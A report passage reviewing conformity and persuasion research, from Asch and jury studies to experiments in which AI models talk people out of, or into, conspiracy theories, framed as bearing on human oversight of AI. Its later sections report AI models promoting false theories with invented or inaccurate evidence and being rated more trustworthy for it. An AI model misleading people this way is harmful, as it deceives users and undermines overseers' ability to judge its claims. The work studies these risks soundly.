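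That is a drop of only a sixth, compared with two thirds in Asch's written version. One likely reason is that the participants weren't sure they were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard found from questionnaires afterwards that many had not realised the others couldn't tell who had given which answer, and thought the effect would have been larger if they had made this clear. A researcher who finds little difference between public and private answers therefore has to check that people believed they were anonymous in private before concluding that they meant what they said in public.

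Writing an answer down before hearing the others made a much larger difference. Face to face, students who wrote on an unsigned sheet that they kept went along with the group only 1.67 times, and those who signed the sheet and handed it in did so 2.52 times. Some anonymous participants wrote on a "Magic Pad", whose top layer erases the text when lifted, so nobody else could learn what they had written. They made 3.90 errors, against 5.92 without a pad. Part of the benefit therefore came from being able to see their first judgment, so the group's answer couldn't blur their memory of it.

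A last variation greatly increased conformity. Deutsch and Gerard told anonymous participants that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Each member's mistakes counted against the group, so the best way to help was to answer correctly. Yet errors rose to an average of 12.47 out of 24. Seven of the fifteen participants mentioned feeling an obligation to the group, which nobody did without the prize. Deutsch and Gerard conclude that belonging to a group had increased normative influence, the wish to meet others' expectations. The prize may also have led participants to assume that the others were looking at the lines more carefully, in which case some of the increase came from informational influence.

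### When accuracy pays

The experiments described so far used American students in the 1950s, and only those competing for theatre tickets could lose a prize by answering wrongly. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 participants, each facing five accomplices. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. Among a randomly chosen group paid for accuracy, the error rate was lower, at 25%. Participants also went along with the group on 38% of political statements, which could not be checked by measurement. Of the personality traits measured, which included intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval, only openness was convincingly related to conformity. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists another replication, from Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, in which 59% of 76 political science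 students conformed at least once, compared with 76% of participants in Asch's experiment.

Paying people for accuracy thus seems to help them resist conforming, at least when they are judging lines. But *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) found that incentives for accuracy made participants less likely to follow accomplices who gave wrong answers on an easy task, but more likely to follow them on a harder one.

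Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose that someone who is right nine times in ten disagrees with a woman about a question with two possible answers. If she is 99.9% sure of her own answer, as she might be when comparing the lengths of two lines, her confidence should fall to about 99.1%, and she should keep her answer. If the question is hard and she is only 60% sure, her confidence should fall to about 14%, and she should switch. So a person who badly wants to be right will look again and trust what they see on an easy task, but will turn to other people on a hard one, where looking again doesn't help much.

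This is reasonable only if the others find the question easier than she does. If they too are right six times in ten, one disagreement should lower her confidence only from 60% to 50%. Deutsch and Gerard argued in 1955 that someone who sees that a question is difficult for everybody has no reason to trust the others' judgment more than their own. They were disputing the common assumption that people rely on a group more whenever a situation is unclear. The participants in the 1996 experiments followed people who were wrong, but whether they yielded or made a fair guess depends on how well informed they could reasonably think those people were.

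The result matters when human judges supervise AI, because those judges mostly face hard questions. If the pattern that Baron and colleagues found extends to such judges, trying to prevent careless judging by paying for correct verdicts or stressing their importance would make judges more careful on questions they can answer themselves. It would also make them rely more on whichever source seems to know the answer when they can't work it out.

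### Pressure from a single questioner

A lone opponent, without a majority behind them, can still put pressure on someone by asking leading questions and criticising the answers. Forensic psychologists call susceptibility to this kind of pressure interrogative suggestibility. In 1984 Gisli Gudjonsson published a test, now called the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, that measures two parts of it separately. An interviewer reads out a short story, has the person recall it, and asks 20 questions, 15 of which imply something that was not in the story. The Yield score counts how many of these suggestions the person accepts. However well the person did, the interviewer then tells them firmly that they made a number of errors and must go through the questions again, trying to be more accurate. The Shift score counts how many answers change.

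The two scores correspond to different moments in an argument. A high Yield score means someone accepts claims that the other party has slipped into a question. Shift measures the reaction to criticism that contains no claim about the story. Since the interviewer doesn't say which answers were wrong, even a person who believes the criticism has no more reason to change one answer than another, unless they were already less sure of some answers.

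Shift counts changes in both directions. Someone who accepts a false suggestion in the first round and rejects it in the second scores the same as someone who gives up a correct answer, so the score combines what this report has called correction and abandonment. Neither score shows what the person privately thinks. One nervous witness may say yes to end the interview, while another may come to remember the story as the question suggested.

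The difference between yielding and being convinced also matters to the courts. *The Psychology of Confessions*, a review of the research, lists tendencies towards compliance and suggestibility among the personal risk factors for false confession. It separates compliant false confessions, in which suspects who know they are innocent confess to escape the pressure or gain some advantage, from internalized ones, in which suspects come to believe they are guilty.

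*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) reports an experiment in which some innocent people signed a confession and some came to believe they were guilty. Participants did a reaction-time task on a computer at either a fast or a slow pace, and the experimenter then falsely accused them of damaging the machine by pressing the wrong key. All of them denied it at first. An accomplice then said either that she had seen the participant hit the key or that she had not. Participants who had worked fast and heard the accomplice incriminate them were more likely to sign a confession, to believe they had done it, and to invent details of how it happened than those who had worked slowly and heard no incriminating witness.

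Some loss of confidence was warranted. A person typing quickly can't remember every keystroke, and an eyewitness with no apparent reason to lie is evidence. The two groups differed in both typing pace and witness testimony, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed. But the participants who invented details had no way of having learned them. Hearing a witness say "I saw you press it" may be a reason for someone to think they pressed the key, but it doesn't give them a memory of doing so.

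Real interrogations last longer and the suspects have far more to lose, yet people still confess to things they haven't done. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of Stephen and Jesse Boorn, two Vermont brothers who confessed in 1819 to killing their sister's husband. A court sentenced both to death, and Stephen was about to hang when the husband turned up alive in another state. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which has collected more than 3,600 American cases since 1989, 13% of the exonerated people had confessed, as had 23% of those in homicide cases. These figures don't show how often innocent suspects confess, because they leave out anyone the police released before trial and anyone whose innocence never came to light. They also don't show how many of the people who confessed believed what they said.

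### Jurors who joined the verdict

Jury deliberation is closer to ordinary argument than interrogation is, because jurors exchange reasons and usually have to agree. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors who had decided felony cases in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The jurors answered after the trial and returned the forms in sealed envelopes. One question asked what their verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury".

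By the most conservative measure, 38% of the juries contained at least one person who would have decided differently. Other ways of defining the jury's verdict raised the figure to as much as 54%. Altogether 351 jurors, about a tenth of the sample, privately disagreed with the majority. Of these, 82 held out and hung the jury, while 269 went along. (The article's abstract says that over a third of jurors disagreed, but its own counts support that figure only as a share of juries.)

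When outnumbered, 35% of jurors who favoured acquittal held out, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction. The standard of proof may partly explain this difference. If several sensible people doubt a defendant's guilt, that is itself some reason to think reasonable doubt exists, so a juror who gives up a preference for conviction may be responding to evidence.

Jurors who went along had been less certain at the first vote than the majority, found it harder to reach a decision and were less likely to feel they had had enough time to express their views. They also reported more often that one or two people had dominated the discussion. These answers look like compliance by people who were unsure and felt outnumbered, but the discussion had also affected what many of them thought. More than 40% said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of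 the other jurors.

The question about a one-person jury can't separate these cases, partly because jurors may have understood it differently. Waters and Hans acknowledge that some may have reported what they thought before deliberating. On that reading, a juror who first favoured conviction and was then persuaded by a good argument would count as a dissenter. Others may have thought the legally correct verdict unfair but followed the judge's instructions anyway. The 269 therefore probably include people who didn't give way to the group. They also omit any juror whom the group pressed into sincerely believing the verdict, since that juror's private answer would match the public one. The same can happen on any panel of judges who deliberate before voting, so a unanimous panel may represent fewer independent opinions than it has members.

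### When a good argument beats a confident one

People in groups can be moved by good arguments, as well as by how many people disagree with them and how confident those people seem. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave students in Paris three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. After answering, each student read one printed argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its author had been. When students who had been wrong read an argument for the right answer, they corrected 18 of 40 answers. When students who had been right read an argument for the wrong answer, they changed none of 35.

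A second puzzle ruled out some other explanations. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for "yes", and 62 of those could then explain the solution correctly. People who had been very confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to change it.

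Trouche and colleagues then asked whether a married person was looking at another married person. The correct answer to this version is "cannot be determined", and the old argument no longer works, though it still mentions the same people. The researchers in effect applied the second test by keeping the surface of the argument and removing what made it valid. Persuasion almost disappeared, with only one of 26 people who had answered correctly giving in to the argument.

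Good arguments kept their advantage in live discussion. When 98 Swiss students tried the first version of the Linda puzzle, 22% of those included in the analysis solved it alone, and 63% were right after talking in groups of three to five. All eleven groups with at least one member who had already solved it adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers excluded one group that heard the right answer but rejected it because a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

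Afterwards, each student worked alone on two new puzzles, one with the same structure and one changed so that the right answer was "cannot be determined". This was a stricter test of agreement than asking for the old answer again in private, because a student who had only memorised "yes" would get the second puzzle wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. The rest may have gone along with their group, or they may have followed the argument at the time without being able to use it again.

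These results are compatible with Asch's, even though his participants often denied what they could plainly see. His accomplices stated their answers without giving reasons, and the experimenter's formal manner discouraged discussion, so a participant couldn't ask the others what they saw or point out what he saw. Trouche and colleagues gave people an argument they could check step by step in their heads, and anyone who did so no longer needed to consider who had made it.

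Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments have their best chance, to find out what people can do under those conditions. Even so, confidence mattered more on one of the three arithmetic problems they gave ten-year-olds. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member ended up right on that problem, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two. In an earlier experiment they cite, on easy mathematical problems, pairs always adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and did so in 7 of 12 cases when it was wrong. They also discuss a physics problem on which discussion made children's answers worse. Solving it required understanding the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the children had presumably never learned, so they could not recognise the better argument. Judges deciding a dispute beyond their own knowledge are in a similar position.

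### Sincere agreement for bad reasons

Asking people again in private is a good way to find those who agree only in public. This would identify most of the students who went along with Asch's group and a suspect who signs a confession to go home. But the participant who came to believe that she had damaged the computer would repeat her confession in private, and the student who now understands why the ball costs five cents would repeat his new answer. Both would count as acceptance under this test, although only the student has been shown a good reason.

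People can come to accept a view without hearing an argument for it. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people faced a group that unanimously disagreed with them on a political question, without any discussion. Their attitudes changed, and the change persisted after the encounter. To learn whether it was warranted, researchers would need to know what participants inferred from the group's agreement. Asking people to explain their answer or solve a new problem, as Trouche and colleagues did, can reveal whether they understand a solution, but most political questions don't have one.

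Many judges in oversight schemes already work alone. A rater who reads an AI's argument on a screen and submits a verdict has no group to please, so removing the audience would change little. A rater persuaded by the argument's length and fluency would probably give the same verdict in private and sincerely believe it.

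## Whether evidence or pressure moves people in conversations with AI

The second test, removing the evidence, can show whether a rater alone with an AI changed their view because of its evidence or because of its fluency and persistence. Researchers remove one element at a time and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

Trouche and colleagues did something similar with a printed argument, but a live conversation is harder to control. A human accomplice who has to argue without evidence may sound less sure, and no two accomplices argue alike. A language model can hold hundreds of conversations under one set of instructions and hundreds more under another, which makes the comparison much better controlled.

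### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories explain events as the secret, malevolent work of powerful people. Many psychologists have supposed that believers hold them to meet needs, such as certainty or control, so counterevidence should have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers may hold the same theory for different reasons, and may know more about it than the sceptic who tries to correct them.

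Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and set out their evidence for it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, knowing that it was an AI. The model's prompt included their reasons, their rating and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. These conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic, and everyone then rated their statement again.

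Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments, treated participants' belief fell by about a fifth. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief also fell in theories that people hold with some passion, such as fraud in the 2020 US presidential election (10.6 points) and plots behind the COVID-19 pandemic (11.8 points). The reduction in belief was still present two months later.

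These are the figures as first published. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the authors had themselves reported the problems to the journal. In September 2026 they posted corrected data in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The correction lowers the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and leaves the average reduction at about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced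 the result in two independent experiments. The effect therefore looks real, but the 2024 design could not show what caused it.

### Taking out one ingredient at a time

The counterevidence is the most obvious explanation for the fall in participants' belief, but they may instead have deferred to the AI because they took it for a neutral and knowledgeable source. The conversation may also have been friendly enough to lower their guard, or have continued until they ran out of objections. The measurement could also be at fault. The statement that participants rated often included their evidence for the theory, and writing out evidence can expose gaps in it, so some participants may have lowered their rating because they doubted a detail rather than the theory.

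*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these possibilities on 2,193 American adults. The first experiment repeated the original conversation with one group and changed a single feature for each of seven other groups. The second compared the full conversation with one written message and with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
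|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (baseline) | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| 1 | Presented the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | Left participants' own evidence out of the rated statement | 164 | 13.3 |
| 1 | Took the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
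| 1 | Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Nothing (baseline) | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Replaced it with a chat about something else | 203 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing facts clearly made a difference. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the AI without facts lowered belief by 7.2 points less than the baseline AI did (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4). Among participants who began above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it after talking to the AI without facts, compared with 16.5% after talking to the baseline AI.

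Other language models then classified the AI's statements. When the AI was not allowed to use evidence, it made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. (A typical claim was that a horizontal rod had held out the flag on the Moon.) It still told participants that their theory was false, but supported this with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, the AI asked the participant in its first message to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11.

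The AI without facts scored almost exactly the same as the baseline AI for building rapport and finding common ground, but it was much less persuasive. The AI that had to inform people scored far lower than the baseline for rapport and about the same for evidence, yet it was not detectably less persuasive. These results are hard to explain if people were mainly responding to a friendly listener.

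In the first experiment, belief also fell further when the AI's first message relied more on facts and reasoned rebuttal, or on sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not associated with larger drops. This is weaker evidence, because the experiment did not randomize messages within a condition, and an AI can rebut some theories with better facts than others. Participants mostly credited facts and logic for their change in belief, but their explanations are weaker evidence still, since people may sincerely give a respectable reason for a change that had another cause.

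Experiments on other subjects have had similar results. Costello and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who studied the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections and found that AI canvassers became much less persuasive when the researchers removed their factual claims.

### Disclosure, debate and length

Several of the other changes removed what might be called pressure, or added a reason to resist it. Participants who were told the conversation was a debate changed their minds about as much as the others did, even though having an opponent to beat might have made them more resistant.

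Brevity did not detectably make the AI less persuasive either. The brief AI wrote 588 words and made 17.7 factual claims per conversation, compared with 1,226 words and 26.2 claims for the baseline AI. It mostly cut pleasantries and kept the evidence. If participants had given way because the amount of text overwhelmed them, halving it should have helped them resist, but their belief fell slightly more than at baseline.

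The single message in the second experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether persistence moves people. Those who read it had no later rounds in which to run out of replies, but Costello and colleagues estimate that it kept 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Any remaining advantage of the conversation could come from the AI answering people's objections or from wearing them down, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. People can also leave a conversation they find oppressive. About 5% of those in the full conversation dropped out before the final rating, compared with under 1% of those who read one message. Counting every dropout as unmoved still leaves the conversation 12.5 points ahead of the unrelated chat.

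People who were told the AI's purpose still changed their minds, which seems reassuring because they were evidently not relying on its neutrality. But listeners should discount a case made by a committed advocate, so if disclosure really made no difference, participants may have failed to discount it. Or they may not have needed to be told, because an AI's purpose is fairly plain when it spends three messages attacking a theory.

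All these comparisons could miss sizable differences. In the first experiment, a difference had to be about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect, for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If disclosure had cut the effect from 10.9 points to 7, the researchers would probably have missed it. Their best estimate is that disclosure reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 2.5.

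The Bayesian analysis provides some evidence that the six changes that left the evidence in place made no difference. For each change, the data were between four and nine times as probable if it made no difference as under the alternative that the researchers had specified. The estimated probability that each version kept at least half of the baseline effect was also 97% or more. So none of these features alone can plausibly account for most of the change in belief. But several could each contribute a point or two, and the experiments never removed them all together.

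### The part that remains without facts

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the change did not depend on evidence. People who merely chatted about an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, perhaps because those who start near the top of a scale tend to drift down when asked again. Subtracting this from the other two figures gives

(3.8 − 1.4) / (10.9 − 1.4) = 2.4 / 9.5 ≈ 0.25

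About a quarter of the reduction thus remained when the AI gave no facts, but this estimate is imprecise. The interval around the 3.8 points runs from 1.4 to 6.3, and that range alone would put the share anywhere from zero to about half.

The subtraction also mixes two experiments. The 1.4 points come from the second, which used a newer model (GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4) and different participants, selected somewhat differently. The experiments were not interchangeable, since the baseline conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points in the second, compared with 10.9 in the first. The AI without facts also used other tactics, such as appeals to think of the victims. If those appeals irritated people, it would have lowered belief less than friendly, fluent conversation does by itself, and the true share would be larger than a quarter.

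The whole quarter can't be counted as yielding, because the AI without facts still said that the theory was false, and a statement from a source that one has reason to trust is evidence. Dropping from 80% to 76% confidence in a theory means treating the conversation as about 1.3 times as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. A participant who thinks that chatbots are even modestly better than chance at recognising false theories could justify a drop of that size. The researchers had instructed the AI to reject whatever theory it met, so its verdict carried no information, but the participants had not been told this and could judge only by what they knew.

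Trust seems to matter somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each additional point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. Yet people whose trust was well below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether the messenger had to be an AI. Among their 955 participants, those who believed they were talking with a human expert changed their minds about as much. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still defer to experts, whether human or artificial.

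Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations in which an AI checked the participant's own claims reduced confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the theory was incorrect did. The effect did not differ significantly between arguments tailored to the participant's information and arguments tailored to their values.

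The three-quarters that did depend on evidence are not necessarily warranted either, and belief may even have fallen too little. A person who moved by the baseline average, from 80.5 to 69.6, treated the whole conversation as only 1.8 times as probable if the theory was false as if it was true. If the AI had presented strong evidence against, say, the theory that the Moon landing was faked, a careful listener should have moved much further. The same experiment may therefore include some people who yielded to a confident AI and many who kept a belief after hearing ample reason to drop it.

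### Champion debaters against a faster opponent

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

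The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid to do research beforehand, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with the control chat, they moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points, while ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

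Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close this gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which may have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

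The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. Normally it replied almost at once with 294 words on average, whereas debaters had needed about a minute and a half to write 54. The constrained AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote 55 words. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6, which excludes a gap close to the original one.

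The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Participants who talked with the constrained AI rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less, while ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

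This suggests that the AI won by supplying more apparent evidence rather than by having a better manner. However, the researchers limited length and speed together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Waiting a minute and a half for a short reply is also duller than getting a full answer at once, and shorter replies leave out explanations and connecting arguments as well as claims.

### Giving money

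Changing a rating costs people no money, and they may do it to please whoever is asking. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others first talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

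The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who did gave more.

People gave money, which makes it less likely that they were only saying what the other party wanted to hear, although the sums were tiny. But a donation is weak evidence of why someone gave. A person may give because they have learned what a donation can do, or because refusing after a ten-minute appeal feels mean. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping people plan how they would act and leading them from small commitments to larger ones, followed by giving information about the good a donation does. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly express a general feeling of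 having been convinced.

To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test an AI that asked for money without using facts, like the one in *Just the Facts*. They note that earlier research found information-dense conversations less effective at producing political action than at changing attitudes. The donation study therefore shows that the AI's lead over professionals extends to behaviour, but it can't show whether the finding about claims does too.

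### Why brevity cost the AI in one case only

Halving the length of the AI's messages had no detectable impact on its ability to change conspiracy beliefs, but shortening them on policy questions reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The second cut was much deeper, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Based on average message lengths and numbers of turns, the constrained AI wrote an estimated 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 without the constraint. It made two-thirds fewer claims, while the brief AI in the conspiracy study made one-third fewer. Even so, the constrained AI kept about 70% of its effect.

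If each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by the same amount, as the logarithmic scale used by Hackenburg and colleagues implies, then their loss of 4.2 points when claims fell from 37 to 12 is about 2.6 points per halving. The milder cut in the study by Costello and colleagues, from 26.2 claims to 17.7, should then reduce it by roughly 1.5 points, which is too small a loss for their study to have detected. They estimated a gain of 2.7 points from brevity, with a loss of 1.5 at the edge of their interval. The two results are therefore compatible, but the calculation doesn't confirm that the same rule applies to both, and the two teams counted claims by different methods.

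The topics also differ. Someone who writes that the Moon landing was faked because the flag looked as if it were waving has told the AI which fact might change their mind, and the AI can supply it in the first few sentences. Further facts may add little. Views on government policy seldom depend on one fact, and a persuader who doesn't know what matters to the other person is more likely to mention it in 37 claims than in 12.

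Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation along with two others, and their data can't show which is right. Each new claim might add a little weight of its own, or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for judging whether the change of mind was warranted. Thirty-seven separate and accurate points can justify a larger change than twelve. But if a listener merely notices that the reasons keep coming, she is responding to how fast the persuader produces them, and an equally fast advocate for the other side could impress her as much. Long, rapid messages also leave less time to think of objections, as in the argument about Reno.

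### Apparent evidence and good evidence

Removing the facts tests whether people respond to something that looks like evidence, but not whether they would notice if the evidence were bad. The people who solved the Linda puzzle could check each step of the argument in their heads. Hardly anyone can do that with the kind of claim the AI made about 9/11, for example that the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000°C according to a government institute. A participant can look it up, trust it, or judge it by whether it sounds right.

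According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims evaluated from the 2024 conspiracy experiments as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Trusting the claims was therefore mostly safe, but participants had no fact-checker to consult as they read them. They may have changed their minds because the claims were true, or only because the claims were specific, relevant and confidently stated.

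The policy conversations are more worrying, because the accuracy of the AI systems there varied widely. Participants were hardly more inclined to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude, and that the number of accurate claims predicted a persuader's success less well than the total number of claims.

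These are only correlations, since nobody assigned false claims at random, and some of the inaccuracies may have been too slight to undermine a sound argument. Still, we would expect these correlations if listeners were poor at telling good evidence from bad during the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report that AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Comparing an AI that uses true facts with one that may use no facts is therefore incomplete. A more demanding comparison is with an AI that may support the wrong answer with any claims, including invented ones.

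## Whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones

In the third test, the persuader switches sides, so its fluency and manner stay roughly the same while the evidence for its position changes. If listeners respond to the quality of evidence, the persuader should persuade them more when it argues for the true side.

### One AI on both sides

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (January 2026, revised July), Costello and colleagues ran this test on 3,996 American adults in four experiments. They asked each participant for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0-to-100 scale. They chose unsure people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways. If the AI had talked believers out of theories and sceptics into them, any difference in the results could have come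 from the listeners rather than the side argued. The AI promoted the theory to a random half of the participants and debunked it for the rest. A fact-checking model with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so promoting a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that lacked the usual safeguards. Its instructions were to make the most compelling case it could, and allowed it to invent evidence on either side. Belief in the theory started at about 55, and rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory or fell by 12.1 when the AI debunked it. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, and its interval includes a debunking advantage of at most one point.

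The standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had much the same effect on 814 other participants, raising belief by 11.9 points or lowering it by 12.9. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations. One participant's rating of the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 before the conversation to 99 after it.

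People who heard the case for a theory received clearly worse evidence. With the standard model, 22.8% of the checkable claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of those against them. Participants' beliefs still shifted about as far toward the theories as away from them.

### Large shifts, ratings and corrections

Debunking and promoting differed more in how the changes were distributed. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promoting moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues infer that promoting persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, whereas debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs more fully. True claims may really be better at producing large changes of mind. The scale could also explain part of the difference, because participants started above the midpoint on average, and someone who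 starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

Participants thought better of the promoting AI, which misled them, than of the debunking AI. Its arguments averaged 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and participants said it told them more they hadn't heard before. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting AI agreed with them while the debunking AI had to challenge them. A developer who used these ratings to identify the more honest AI would have chosen the promoting one.

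The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the promoting conversations. But people misled outside an experiment seldom get a correction like this, which came immediately and from an AI that could use the whole earlier conversation.

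In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a public social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much less effect. The largest increase in favourable posts, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 8.8 points and may have been due to chance, although that model had raised private belief by 23.2 points. Many of Asch's students said things in public that they didn't believe, whereas these participants found a theory more plausible but were still reluctant to support it publicly. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that may be false because it could damage their reputation.

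### Restricting the AI to accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the standard GPT-4o but told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points among the 818 participants, but promoting now raised belief by only 4.6 points.

| Experiment | AI | Rise when promoting (points) | Fall when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
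|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 | GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

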